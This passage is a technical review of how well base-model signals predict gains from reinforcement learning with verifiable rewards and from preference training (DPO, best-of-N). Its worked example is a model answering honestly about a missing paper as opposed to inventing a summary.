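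Duan sampled the base models up to 256 times on each problem and the trained models 64 times. The outcome was the gain, defined as the pass rate after training minus the pass rate before. The analysis covered problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its samples.

A weak correlation between a signal and the gains could mean that the signal is poor or that the gains are mostly random. To tell these apart, Duan estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any signal could be expected to reach with the average gain over the runs. The calculation has four steps:

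1. Split the runs into two halves and average the gain on each problem within each half.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of averages, and average it over all possible splits. Call the result r.
3. Convert r into the reliability of the average over all runs, R = 2r/(1 + r).
4. Take the square root of R.

R estimates how much of the variation in the average gains comes from differences that the runs share. The rest is specific to the particular runs, so even predictions that matched the shared part perfectly would have a correlation of only √R with the averages. If r were 0.68, for instance, R would be 0.81 and this ceiling would be 0.90.

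With only runs from unrelated groups, the ceiling was 0.89 for the first base model and 0.90 for the second. Different runs therefore improve many of the same problems, so a good predictor should be possible. Part of this agreement is artificial, because every run's gain subtracts the same estimate of the base pass rate. If the base samples underestimate the pass rate on a problem, all the runs appear to gain on it. When Duan used separate base samples for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84.

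A ceiling of 0.9 applies to the average of several runs, but a developer usually wants to predict a single run. Differences that the runs shared accounted for only 28% and 36% of the variance in a single run's gains. Even a perfect predictor of those shared differences would therefore correlate with a new run at only about 0.53 or 0.60, the square roots of 0.28 and 0.36.

### How much the available signals capture

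The following table gives the rank correlation of each signal with the average gain for the 127 and 191 problems that had a demonstration from a larger model of the same family.

| Signal before training | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Base pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean log-probability of a solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Worst-step log-probability | 0.47 | 0.21 |
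| Number of tokens outside the top 16 | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on these problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The success probability, measured directly by sampling, was one of the weaker signals. It explains about 4% of the predictable variation for the first model and 10% for the second, calculated by dividing its squared correlation by R. The sequence log-probability did better for both models, but it falls as solutions get longer, and longer solutions also went with smaller gains. The number of tokens outside the top 16 was a strong signal for the first model, but its interval for the second included zero.

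The larger model's pass rate correlated most strongly with gains for both base models, even though it doesn't measure the base model's probabilities. It probably reflects which problems are within reach of that family of models. Duan also combined all the signals in a statistical model, which did no better than the best single signal. At best, the signals explained 30% of the predictable variation in gains for the first base model (95% interval 19% to 48%) and 24% for the second (14% to 38%).

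A problem's subject and apparent difficulty account for little of the missing information. Duan had a language model label each problem for features such as its topic, the number of steps and the need for a key insight. For the first base model, these labels explained only 2% of the predictable variation. Which problems improve also varies between models. On 152 problems that both base models sometimes solved, the correlation between their gains was just 0.25.

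A low pass rate can have several causes, and training fixes some more easily than others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. On the first, it usually reasons correctly but runs out of tokens before answering, while on the second it usually pursues a wrong idea. Training the model to be concise would help only with the first problem.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) supports this explanation. It divides changes in pass@1 on physics and mathematics problems into parts, one of which comes from whether the model finishes within the token limit. Where the base model often ran out of tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Kang and colleagues also used a limit of about 8,000 tokens, so finishing may explain some of the pass@1 advantage that their models got from short solutions.

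Duan's results show a similar effect. The main analysis of the second base model left out problems on which more than a quarter of the base samples lacked a final answer. When Duan put those problems back, the shared part of a single run's variance rose from 36% to 87%, and the signals explained 41% of the predictable variation instead of 24%. Results are most consistent across runs on problems where the base model fails to complete an answer in the required form. Counting unfinished and badly formatted responses separately therefore gives a developer some information about gains that the pass rate leaves out.

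### Gain and final accuracy

The same signals explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in the final pass rate, compared with 30% and 24% for the gain. The final pass rate is the starting rate plus the gain, so anything that measures the starting rate automatically predicts part of the final rate.

The starting pass rate can appear to be a good predictor of the final rate even when it doesn't predict where training helps. Suppose that, across problems, starting rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, gains have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the two are uncorrelated. The final rates then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and their correlation with the starting rates is 3/5, or 0.6.

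For the first base model, Duan measured both correlations at three levels of difficulty, this time without requiring a solution from the larger model.

| Base pass rate of the problems | Correlation of base pass rate with gain | Correlation with final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to about 10% | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| About 10% to 50% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 50% to 100% | −0.79 | 0.90 |

On the easiest problems, the pass rate before training correlates positively with the final pass rate but negatively with the gain from training. A problem that starts at 95% will almost certainly have a high final rate, but it can gain at most 5 percentage points.

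Sampling error adds to the difference. If the base model solves a problem more often in the samples than its true rate, its estimated pass rate is too high and the estimated gain is too low, which lowers their correlation. This error isn't negligible. At a true rate of 5%, an estimate from 256 samples has a standard error of about 1.4 points, while the average gains of the ten runs on the second base model ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 points. Using separate base samples for the prediction and the gain removes the effect.

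Kang and colleagues predicted final accuracy, so their high correlations also partly reflect the models' starting accuracy. Their comparison of pass@1 with pass@64 is still fair, because both were measured on the same benchmarks as final accuracy. But an R² of 0.9 for final accuracy doesn't mean that pass@64 explains 90% of the differences in how much the models improved.

### Using an earlier training run

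If independent runs on the same base model tend to improve the same problems, the results of one run should help predict those of another. Duan tested this by setting aside each run in turn and predicting its gains from those of a single checkpoint made by an unrelated group. The average correlation was 0.52 for the first base model and 0.34 for the second. The best signal computed from the base model reached 0.36 and 0.17, and the larger model's pass rate reached 0.38 and 0.22. The checkpoint predicted gains better than the best base-model signal for 17 of the 18 runs.

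When the two sides used separate base samples, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. These were still higher than the correlations for the best base-model signal (0.28 and 0.16) and the larger model (0.28 and 0.21). Some of the checkpoint's original lead therefore came from the shared error in the base pass rate.

An earlier run has an advantage because its results reflect what training changed. If reinforcement learning reliably teaches a base model to finish its answers, or to stop making a certain algebraic mistake, the earlier run's gains will include that effect even if nobody has identified it. The gains also include effects peculiar to that run, which averaging several runs reduces. For the first base model, one other run gave a correlation of 0.54, two gave 0.62, four gave 0.66 and seven gave 0.67. These correlations are slightly too high because they include the two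 distilled runs, which closely resemble their teacher.

The procedure needs a few dozen samples per problem from the base model and one trained checkpoint, but no demonstrations. Someone must already have trained the same base model, because gains hardly carry over from one base model to another. The earlier run should probably also have rewarded similar behavior. All of Duan's checkpoints came from training on mathematics, so there is no reason from those results to think that one of them could predict which requests about missing papers would improve.

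For a new base model, a developer could try a short pilot run. Duan didn't test this, and Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not have the best final accuracy.

Duan's paper is a single-author preprint about two small models, while the paper by Kang and colleagues was peer-reviewed and appeared at ICLR 2026. Duan's main results also exclude every problem that the base model never solved in its samples, and a prompt like the one about the missing paper would usually be excluded. The correlations therefore apply to prompts on which success is uncommon but observable, and don't show how well any signal works on rarer behaviors.

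### Why a proxy can rank models well and prompts poorly

Pass@64, averaged over a benchmark, measures roughly how many problems the model solves often enough for training to use those successes. It predicts the overall result well if training improves a fairly stable share of those problems, regardless of which ones improve. Similarly, an insurer can predict the number of claims from 100,000 customers without knowing which customers will make them.

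Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose the prediction errors on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 10 points. A predicted gain of 5 points on one prompt is then nearly useless, because the actual result could easily be a loss of 5 points or a gain of 15. But if the errors are independent, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of only about 0.3 points, so two models with predicted averages 3 points apart would almost always rank in the predicted order. Real errors aren't fully independent, because one bad training run can lower the results on many prompts at once, but much of the error still cancels.

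The two studies also tested their predictors on cases that varied by different amounts. Kang and colleagues compared models trained on very different amounts and kinds of data. Duan compared problems whose base pass rates all lay between zero and about 10%, a range so narrow that even a useful measure could show little difference between them. The Qwen3 results show that ranking models is just as difficult when their final accuracies are close.

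A weak signal can still help a developer choose a large batch of prompts. If gains are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, choosing the top tenth of prompts by a signal with a correlation of 0.17 raises their average gain by about 3 points, and a correlation of 0.34 raises it by about 6. For a single prompt, the same signals would reduce the standard deviation of the prediction error only from 10 points to 9.9 and 9.4, respectively.

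## Why training falls short of the estimate or goes beyond it

A base model's pass@64 can predict how models will rank after training without limiting what any of them achieves. If RLVR only made existing successes more frequent, a problem that the base model can't solve in a very large number of tries would stay unsolved after training, and the base model's pass@k at a large k would be a ceiling on the trained model's pass@1. Many trained models score well below that ceiling, and a few seem to score above it.

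### The case for a ceiling

Yue and colleagues compared the repeated-sampling curves of base models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, which another group had trained with GRPO straight after pretraining, rewarding only correct answers. The trained models led at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the largest base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Two further trained models, chosen for their strong results on the 2024 AIME, also lost their early lead, which had reached nearly 30 points.

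Curves cross in this way if training improves performance on some problems at the expense of others. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 1% of the time, and training raises this to 50% on half of them and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. The curves cross at about k = 69.

In mathematics, lucky answers may explain part of the base models' lead at large sample counts, as Wen and colleagues' stricter count suggested. Luck is a less likely explanation in programming, where a wrong program seldom passes every test by chance, and Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained models there too. Yue and colleagues also treated the base model's pass@256 as a ceiling and found that models trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms all remained far below it when given a single response.

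Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right after reinforcement learning but had gotten wrong before it, when the model always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 64 responses to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29.

However, the base model solved these 29 problems fairly often, with an average success rate of 23.5% and a pass@8 of 78%. The check shows that a single deterministic answer can miss an ability, but it provides no evidence about problems with a success probability below 1%. Even for problems like these, solving 29 out of 29 is compatible with the base model being unable to solve up to about 10% of the problems that training fixes.

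### What "sharpening" means

Training with a reward makes rewarded responses more likely. Researchers often say that RLVR "sharpens" the base model's distribution, but literal sharpening raises each response's probability to a power and rescales, which makes likely responses more likely whether or not they are correct. In the missing-paper example, the base model begins with "No" 2% of the time. Sharpening the first-word probabilities with a power of four would cut this to about two in ten million, whereas rewarding honest answers would raise it, provided that training sampled some.

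*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base with power sampling, which approximates literal sharpening without training. On MATH500, power sampling raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent gain, but reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. All methods had the same limit of 8,192 tokens.

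Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the AIME solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. The substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Forcing only the first word to be "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain.

The base model could therefore write most of a successful solution but rarely made certain choices. If a solution depends on five such choices and the base model makes each with a probability of 20%, it makes all five in only 0.03% of responses, so 256 samples would probably contain no success. The substitution method also reached a pass@256 of 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Training had evidently made some solutions harder to sample, even though the trained model's choices could lead the base model to them.

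### How training loses rare successes

Zhou explains such losses by sorting prompts according to how often the base model succeeds on them. The table adds the chance that all eight responses in a group fail.

| Type of prompt | Base success probability | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| Solved-easy | above 60% | below 0.1% |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% | 0.1% to 43% |
| Boundary | about 0.2% to 10% | 43% to 98% |
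| Out of reach | below about 0.2% | above 98% |

If training makes the model settle on its usual answer, the model can lose the correct answers it occasionally gives on boundary prompts, because training seldom samples one to reinforce. This does no harm on easy prompts, where the usual answer is correct, and little harm on out-of-reach prompts, where the model almost never succeeds.

Zhou formalizes this with a two-mode model. Responses to a prompt belong either to a correct family, with total probability w, or to an incorrect one, with probability 1 − w. Training eventually shifts all the probability to one family. If w is at or above some threshold, the probability shifts to the correct family, and pass@k rises to 1, a gain of (1 − w)^k. If w is below the threshold, it shifts to the incorrect family, and pass@k falls to 0, a loss of 1 − (1 − w)^k.

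Suppose the threshold is 1% and the base model solves one prompt with probability w = 5% and another with w = 0.2%. After training, the model always solves the first and never the second. Average pass@1 rises from 2.6% to 50%, but average pass@256 falls from 70% to 50%.

A group with no success produces no update, so it doesn't directly reward the incorrect family. Zhou argues that the damage comes mostly from training on easier prompts, which makes the model less varied in general because all prompts share the same parameters. Suppose a developer also trains on ordinary requests for summaries, where "The" is a good first word. This might reduce the probability of "No" on the missing-paper prompt from 2% to 0.2%. The success probability would then fall from 0.002 to 0.0002, and the chance of a success in 256 tries from 40% to 5%, even though no update had favored an invented summary of that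 paper.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level problems in three GRPO runs to measure the losses. The average results on test problems followed the usual pattern.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| After GRPO | 25.1% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |

The fall at k = 256 is about the size of the variation between runs. Pass@256 fell much more on boundary prompts in a separate set of 3,000, by an average of 39 points. These prompts were not in the training data, so updates on other prompts must have caused the whole loss.

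The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Zhou counts 654 boundary prompts that the base model solved and the trained model did not, but only 201 when all prompts are included. Boundary prompts are part of that total, so the two figures can't both be correct under the same definition, and the paper doesn't reconcile them.

Some single-run comparisons help explain the loss on boundary prompts. Pass@1 was 25.0% after both 300 and 1,000 updates, but the loss grew from 16 points to 39, so more than half of it came after pass@1 had stopped improving. In another run, Zhou left out the training prompts on which all eight base-model responses had failed, and the loss was only 12 points. If those prompts had produced no updates, removing them should have made little difference. Perhaps some later groups of responses to them contained one or two successes, and the resulting updates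 made the model commit too early.

Zhou's remedy keeps those prompts in training but replaces the reward with a penalty for departing from the base model. Across three runs, this raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, and boundary prompts no longer lost coverage on average. Some of the shortfall from the base model's pass@k is therefore avoidable. The experiment used one base model, so the best settings may differ for others.

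### Reinforcement learning straight after pretraining

Bansal and colleagues argue that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning causes the loss of coverage. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and started further training from checkpoints along the way. When they fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions and then used GRPO, the GRPO stage raised pass@1 on GSM8K but slightly lowered pass@32. Applying GRPO directly to the checkpoint raised both. After only four billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%.

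The proposed explanation is that the model had already been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning mainly refined what it had learned. Without those solutions, the model had to find its own during reinforcement learning.

But fine-tuning can't be necessary for sharpening, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues studied also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their base versions still solved more problems at large k. The values of k may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while the curves in Yue and colleagues' study often crossed at larger values. In the example of 100 problems, pass@32 rises from about 28% to 50%, even though pass@256 falls by 42 points. A gain at k = 32 is real and useful, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems the base model couldn't.

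Two choices in the experiment also make the gains look more reliable than they were. Only the base models saw worked examples in the prompt, so the comparison mixes the effects of training with those of the prompt. The reported results also exclude runs that failed to improve at all, which occurred for some checkpoints between four and ten billion tokens. A developer who wants to predict the result of a single run would need to count those failures.

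A higher pass@k before reinforcement learning did not always lead to a larger gain. On the harder MATH problems, a four-billion-parameter model started higher than the small one but improved no more. Adding ten billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining increased its gain substantially. Sampling more responses per prompt during training did not change the final result. Larger samples contain rare successes more often, so a shortage of successes was probably not the main constraint in that experiment.

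Fine-tuning on outside solutions increased coverage further. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K were higher than after direct reinforcement learning.

### Problems that start with no observed success

A stronger test of the ceiling uses problems that the base model never solved in its samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that many such problems became solvable. In each of three rounds, the method samples up to 256 responses to every training problem. It picks ten problems that the model solves only after many tries and ten that need slightly more than 256. It briefly fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then runs GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

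The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed to solve 538 problems in 256 tries per problem, counting each model's failures separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of them.

Sampling luck accounts for some of these, since a second batch from an unchanged model would also solve some problems that the first batch missed. But it would miss about as many that the first batch had solved. The curriculum models left 350 problems unsolved, of which 312 were among the original 538, so 226 problems had gone from unsolved to solved and only 38 had gone the other way. That difference is far too large for luck alone. The paper's counts are inconsistent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 86 unsolved problems listed at the start while the pass@256 figures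 imply about 53. The totals for all five models agree more closely.

A base model that never solves a problem in testing may still have a small chance of solving it, even if training then produces a real improvement. For example, raising the success probability from 0.1% to 1% increases the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries from 23% to 92%. Sampling the base model 10,000 times on each of the 226 problems would show how many it could already solve some of the time.

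Formatting or unfinished answers may also have hidden some successes. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of MATH500 with a single response, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Weaker mathematics alone seems unlikely to explain that gap. Ordinary RLVR then raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The average change was −0.5 points, even though there were large effects in both directions.

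The curriculum result also doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because the teacher's solutions give the model successful responses that it might never have sampled. GRPO can then make similar responses more frequent.

Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning can itself expand what a model can solve. A longer run draws more samples, which is one reason to expect this. With groups of eight, 100 visits to the missing-paper prompt give 800 samples, which have an 80% chance of including at least one honest answer if the success probability stays at 0.002. A long run can therefore teach a model behavior that the base model can produce but didn't in 256 samples.

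Du and colleagues found that training length matters in a smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A short run mostly taught the model to put its answers in the required format. When they restarted training from the apparent plateau and ran 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This suggests that the model's reasoning improved, but single-response accuracy could also rise because the model more often gives correct answers it could already produce.

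Training can also go beyond the estimate by combining skills from easier tasks, as it did on Prakash and Buvanesh's graph-search task, where the base model had never succeeded. Suppose a hard task needs ten steps and the model gets each right 40% of the time. It then completes all ten in about one response out of 10,000. It completes a two-step version 16% of the time, so most groups of eight responses will contain a success. If training on short versions raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model will complete the ten-step task about 60% of the time, even if it had never done so before. An estimate made only on the hard task would miss this possibility.

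### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu formalize the idea of a ceiling as the "base model barrier". They study a simplified model that writes responses of fixed length N, choosing each token from k options. Every prompt has exactly one correct response, and training adjusts only the final linear layer. They also assume that some setting of this layer scores each correct token at least γ higher than every alternative, as long as the response so far is correct. A perfect model therefore exists, and they study how many reward checks training needs to find one.

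The answer depends on the likelihood quantile, Q(ε). To find it, rank the prompts by the probability that the base model gives to the correct response, and take the value that separates the lowest share ε from the rest. To reduce the average error to ε using rewards for complete responses only, their method needs roughly

(1/Q(ε) + 1/ε) / γ²

reward checks, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that there are cases in which every learning method needs at least on the order of 1/(Q(ε)·γ²) checks. The barrier therefore isn't a weakness of one algorithm.

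Suppose responses have 20 tokens with ten options each. The base model gives the correct response a probability of at least 1% on 90% of prompts, but on the other 10% it does no better than random guessing, which succeeds with probability 10^(−20). For a target error of 20%, 1/Q is at most 100. For a target of 5%, the model must also learn some of the hard prompts, and 1/Q is 10^20.

More pretraining data lowers the error rate at which the barrier appears but doesn't remove it. In the worst case, a base model trained on n correct examples may do no better than guessing on a share of prompts proportional to 1/(γ²n). Pretraining on the same examples can already reduce the error to about that level, so training with rewards for complete responses becomes impractical at roughly the error rate that pretraining can reach alone.

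These lower bounds apply to the hardest cases that satisfy the assumptions. In practice, success on some prompts may help the model succeed on others, as in the graph-search task. A behavior with many acceptable wordings is also easier to find than a unique correct response.

In this theory, a process reward checks after every token whether the response is still correct, so the learner can try options for the first token until one passes, keep it, and move on to the next. Random guessing then needs about ten tries for each of the 20 tokens, or 200 in total, instead of 10^20 tries at the complete response. The worst-case number of checks grows as N·k rather than k^N.

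The base model also no longer needs a reasonable chance of writing the whole response, only of writing each correct token after a correct beginning. If a response has 20 tokens and each correct token has a probability of one half, the complete response has a probability of about one in a million, but the learner can find it with about 40 checks on average. An estimate of p(x) from complete responses would greatly overstate the difficulty of training with such a reward.

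Few real tasks have a checker that can identify every wrong token immediately, and denser rewards alone did not make training succeed on the graph-search task. Partial rewards help only if they distinguish promising beginnings from others and the model sometimes samples the promising ones.

### When the estimate is a useful limit

The base model's pass@k is most useful as a limit for RLVR runs that reward only the final outcome, sample every response from the model being trained, and include few easier tasks that teach the same steps. For these runs, the appropriate k is roughly the number of responses drawn per prompt. A run that visits each prompt 20 times and samples eight responses each time draws 160 per prompt, so pass@160 estimates the share of prompts on which it would succeed at least once if training on other prompts had no effect. For the missing paper, the chance of at least one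 success in 160 draws is 27%. A pass@k measured with far fewer samples would be too low to serve as a limit.

The estimate is an approximate limit, because training on other prompts can raise or lower the success probability before the first success appears. To reach that limit, training must also preserve the base model's existing successes, which ordinary GRPO often fails to do on boundary prompts.

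Teacher solutions, step-by-step rewards and easier versions of a task can take training past the original estimate. After adding solutions or easier tasks, a developer can sample the updated model again, as the curriculum method does in each round. The new pass@k reflects what the model has learned so far and gives a better limit for the next stage of reinforcement learning. With step-by-step rewards, it is more relevant to measure how often the model passes each step when the earlier steps are correct.

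## What carries over to training on human preferences

No answer checker exists for tone, tact or candor, so training has to rely on human preferences. These rewards are noisy because people disagree. They are also graded, since one invented summary of the missing paper can score higher than another. The success probability p(x) still determines how often the model gives an honest answer during training, but the result also depends on how strongly people prefer honest answers and on what else they reward.

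### What a divided preference is worth

Preference training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. Angelica Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, combine this assumption with the exact solution of the training objective. If a share α of raters prefers response A to response B, perfect training multiplies the reference model's ratio of A's probability to B's by

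(α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

In the missing-paper example, if all honest answers have one reward and all invented summaries have another, the optimum at β = 0.1 and a starting p(x) of 0.002 depends heavily on α.

| Raters who prefer the honest answer | Factor on the odds of honesty | Success probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7 | 1.5% |
| 60% | 58 | 10% |
| 70% | 4,800 | 91% |
| 80% | 1 million | 99.95% |

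The earlier example, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, corresponds to an α of 73%. If fewer than half of the raters prefer honest answers, training makes those answers rarer.

A developer can estimate α by asking people to compare honest answers with invented summaries. A hundred comparisons give a standard error of about five percentage points. If the estimate is 60%, changing α by one standard error puts the optimum at 1.5% in one direction and 49% in the other. Measuring p(x) precisely therefore does little to determine the optimum while α is uncertain.

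### How often a sampled pair is informative

In online preference training, a comparison of two sampled responses bears directly on honesty only if exactly one of them is honest, which happens with probability

2p(1 − p)

The share of pairs that are informative is 0.4% at p = 0.002 and 9.5% at p = 0.05, and it peaks at 50% when p = 0.5. At p = 0.002, collecting 100 informative pairs about the missing paper would take about 25,000 comparisons. If 60% of raters prefer honesty, about 60 of those 100 labels would favor the honest answer and 40 the invented one.

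Sampling usually costs less than human judgment, so the developer could screen samples before raters compare them. About 50,000 samples would contain 100 honest answers. An automatic judge could pick out candidates, and a person could read them and discard the many false positives. Raters could then compare each honest answer with an invented summary. This would take 100 comparisons instead of 25,000, in addition to the time spent reading candidates.

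The other 99.6% of pairs still affect training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) relates progress in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of the reward across responses to a prompt. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), half the frequency of informative pairs. With graded rewards, however, the variance can be large for reasons unrelated to the desired behavior. If honest answers score one point higher on average and scores among invented summaries have a standard deviation of 0.5, honesty accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Nearly all of the training signal then concerns other qualities, such as fluency.

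*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that, with Qwen3-1.7B, an active method for choosing which pairs to label in online DPO had no statistically significant advantage over random sampling. The tests covered broad goals such as harmlessness, so they don't rule out a benefit from searching for one rare behavior.

### Training on fixed pairs

DPO can also train on a fixed set of pairs whose responses come from people or other models. If a person writes an honest answer to every request about a missing paper, every pair is informative, however small p(x) is. The starting model still affects training because its probabilities enter the loss.

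For one pair, let m be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and let m_ref be the same difference under the reference model. The DPO loss is

log(1 + e^(−β(m − m_ref)))

Training starts from the reference model, so m equals m_ref and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.69. If the reference model favors the rejected response by c nats, m_ref is −c. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only once m is above zero, which means that m − m_ref is above c and the loss is below

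log(1 + e^(−βc))

For c = 50 and β = 0.1, the ranking flips only when the loss falls below 0.0067, about a hundredth of its starting value. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls, from 0.5 to 0.0067 by that point, so training on the pair slows down long before the ranking flips.

Length alone can produce a gap of 50 nats, so the response need not be unusually bad. If tokens average a log-probability of −0.3, a preferred response 167 tokens longer than the rejected one has a total log-probability about 50 nats lower. Angelica Chen and colleagues, who prove the flipping condition, found that the pairs hardest to flip were substantially longer than the easy ones.

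How the base model ranks two particular responses is weak evidence about p(x). If its only honest answer to the missing-paper request is one stock sentence, that sentence has a probability of 0.002. A particular invented summary of 400 tokens might have a probability of e^(−120). The model then gives the honest answer a log-probability 114 nats higher, but still invents a summary in 499 of 500 samples.

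Behavior can also change without a flip. Raising the margin between every honest answer and every invented summary by 10 nats is enough to reach the 98% success probability calculated earlier. At β = 0.1, the loss on those pairs would then be 0.31, whereas overcoming a gap of 50 nats requires reducing the loss to 0.0067.

Even a perfectly trained model may still favor the rejected response. At c = 50 and β = 0.1, the optimum given by the formula with α favors the preferred response only if more than 99.3% of raters choose it. If 80% choose it, the optimum still favors the rejected response by 36 nats. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that the two methods pursue different objectives in such cases. The RLHF optimum keeps the reference model's ranking, while DPO on a single recorded preference pushes the margin upward without limit.

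### Ranking accuracy and what followed

Angelica Chen and colleagues introduced the flipping condition to explain why preference-trained models have surprisingly low ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset with several raters per pair, four such models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length. Without that adjustment, perfect training would have given median accuracies of 93% to 99% over a range of values of β.

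They then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on one dataset of human preferences. In the Pythia run they report in most detail, the loss fell steadily, mostly because the margin grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. At the lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model misranked.

How much this matters depends on whether ranking accuracy predicts what the model writes. Angelica Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. During DPO training, it rose together with win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's responses to a competitor's) while the model was close to the reference model. As the model moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) offers an explanation. A model can rank the recorded pairs better while moving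 probability to bad responses that appear in none of them. This improves the loss but lowers the win rate.

DPO can also fail because of the mix of comparisons in its training data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single adjustable parameter. Raising the first response's probability necessarily lowers the second's. The model starts with equal probabilities and an average reward of 1. With one mix of comparisons, DPO cut the best response's probability from 33% to 21% and the average reward to 0.895. When each pair of responses appeared equally often in the data, DPO raised the average reward to 1.17. A developer therefore can't infer from good demonstrations or a falling loss that the desired behavior has become more common.

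In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the fading gradient, which they call premature satisfaction. Even a reference model already trained on preferences misranked about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Their method, HyPO, replaces m_ref with zero whenever it is negative, so the gradient stays strong until the model itself ranks the pair correctly. In a direct comparison from the same starting model, the model trained with HyPO ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, against 55.9% for DPO, and a judge preferred its responses 55.9% of the time.

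The full method also uses a better reference model and adds an extra margin. It beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across four scores for Llama 3 models, and the change to m_ref alone accounted for about 4.7 of those points. *FocalPO* (2025) reports results that seem opposite but don't directly conflict. Emphasizing incorrectly ranked pairs did worse than DPO and emphasizing correctly ranked ones did better, but FocalPO sorts pairs by the reward that DPO infers from the change relative to the reference model, whereas HyPO uses the reference model's own ranking. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify errors when the reference model is right and the label is wrong.

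### The best reward among N samples

For graded rewards, the best-reward-of-N curve replaces the repeated-sampling curve. The developer samples N responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and keeps the highest score. The curve plots the average of these highest scores across prompts against N. If rewards are only 0 or 1, this average equals pass@N.

The estimator generalizes as well. Sort the n sampled rewards from lowest to highest. The average best reward over all groups of N is the sum of the sorted rewards, with the i-th one weighted by

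C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N)

which is the chance that it is the highest in a random group. With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5, the mean is 2 and the estimated best of two is 3.33.

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is an early example of training on such samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that its developers fine-tuned it further on the best of n responses. If the model imitated those responses perfectly, its average reward would equal the height of the curve at n. One round of perfect imitation could therefore gain at most the difference between that height and the average reward of a single sample, as measured by the reward model.

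Researchers also want to know how far this selection moves the model's behavior from the base model. The usual formula for the KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

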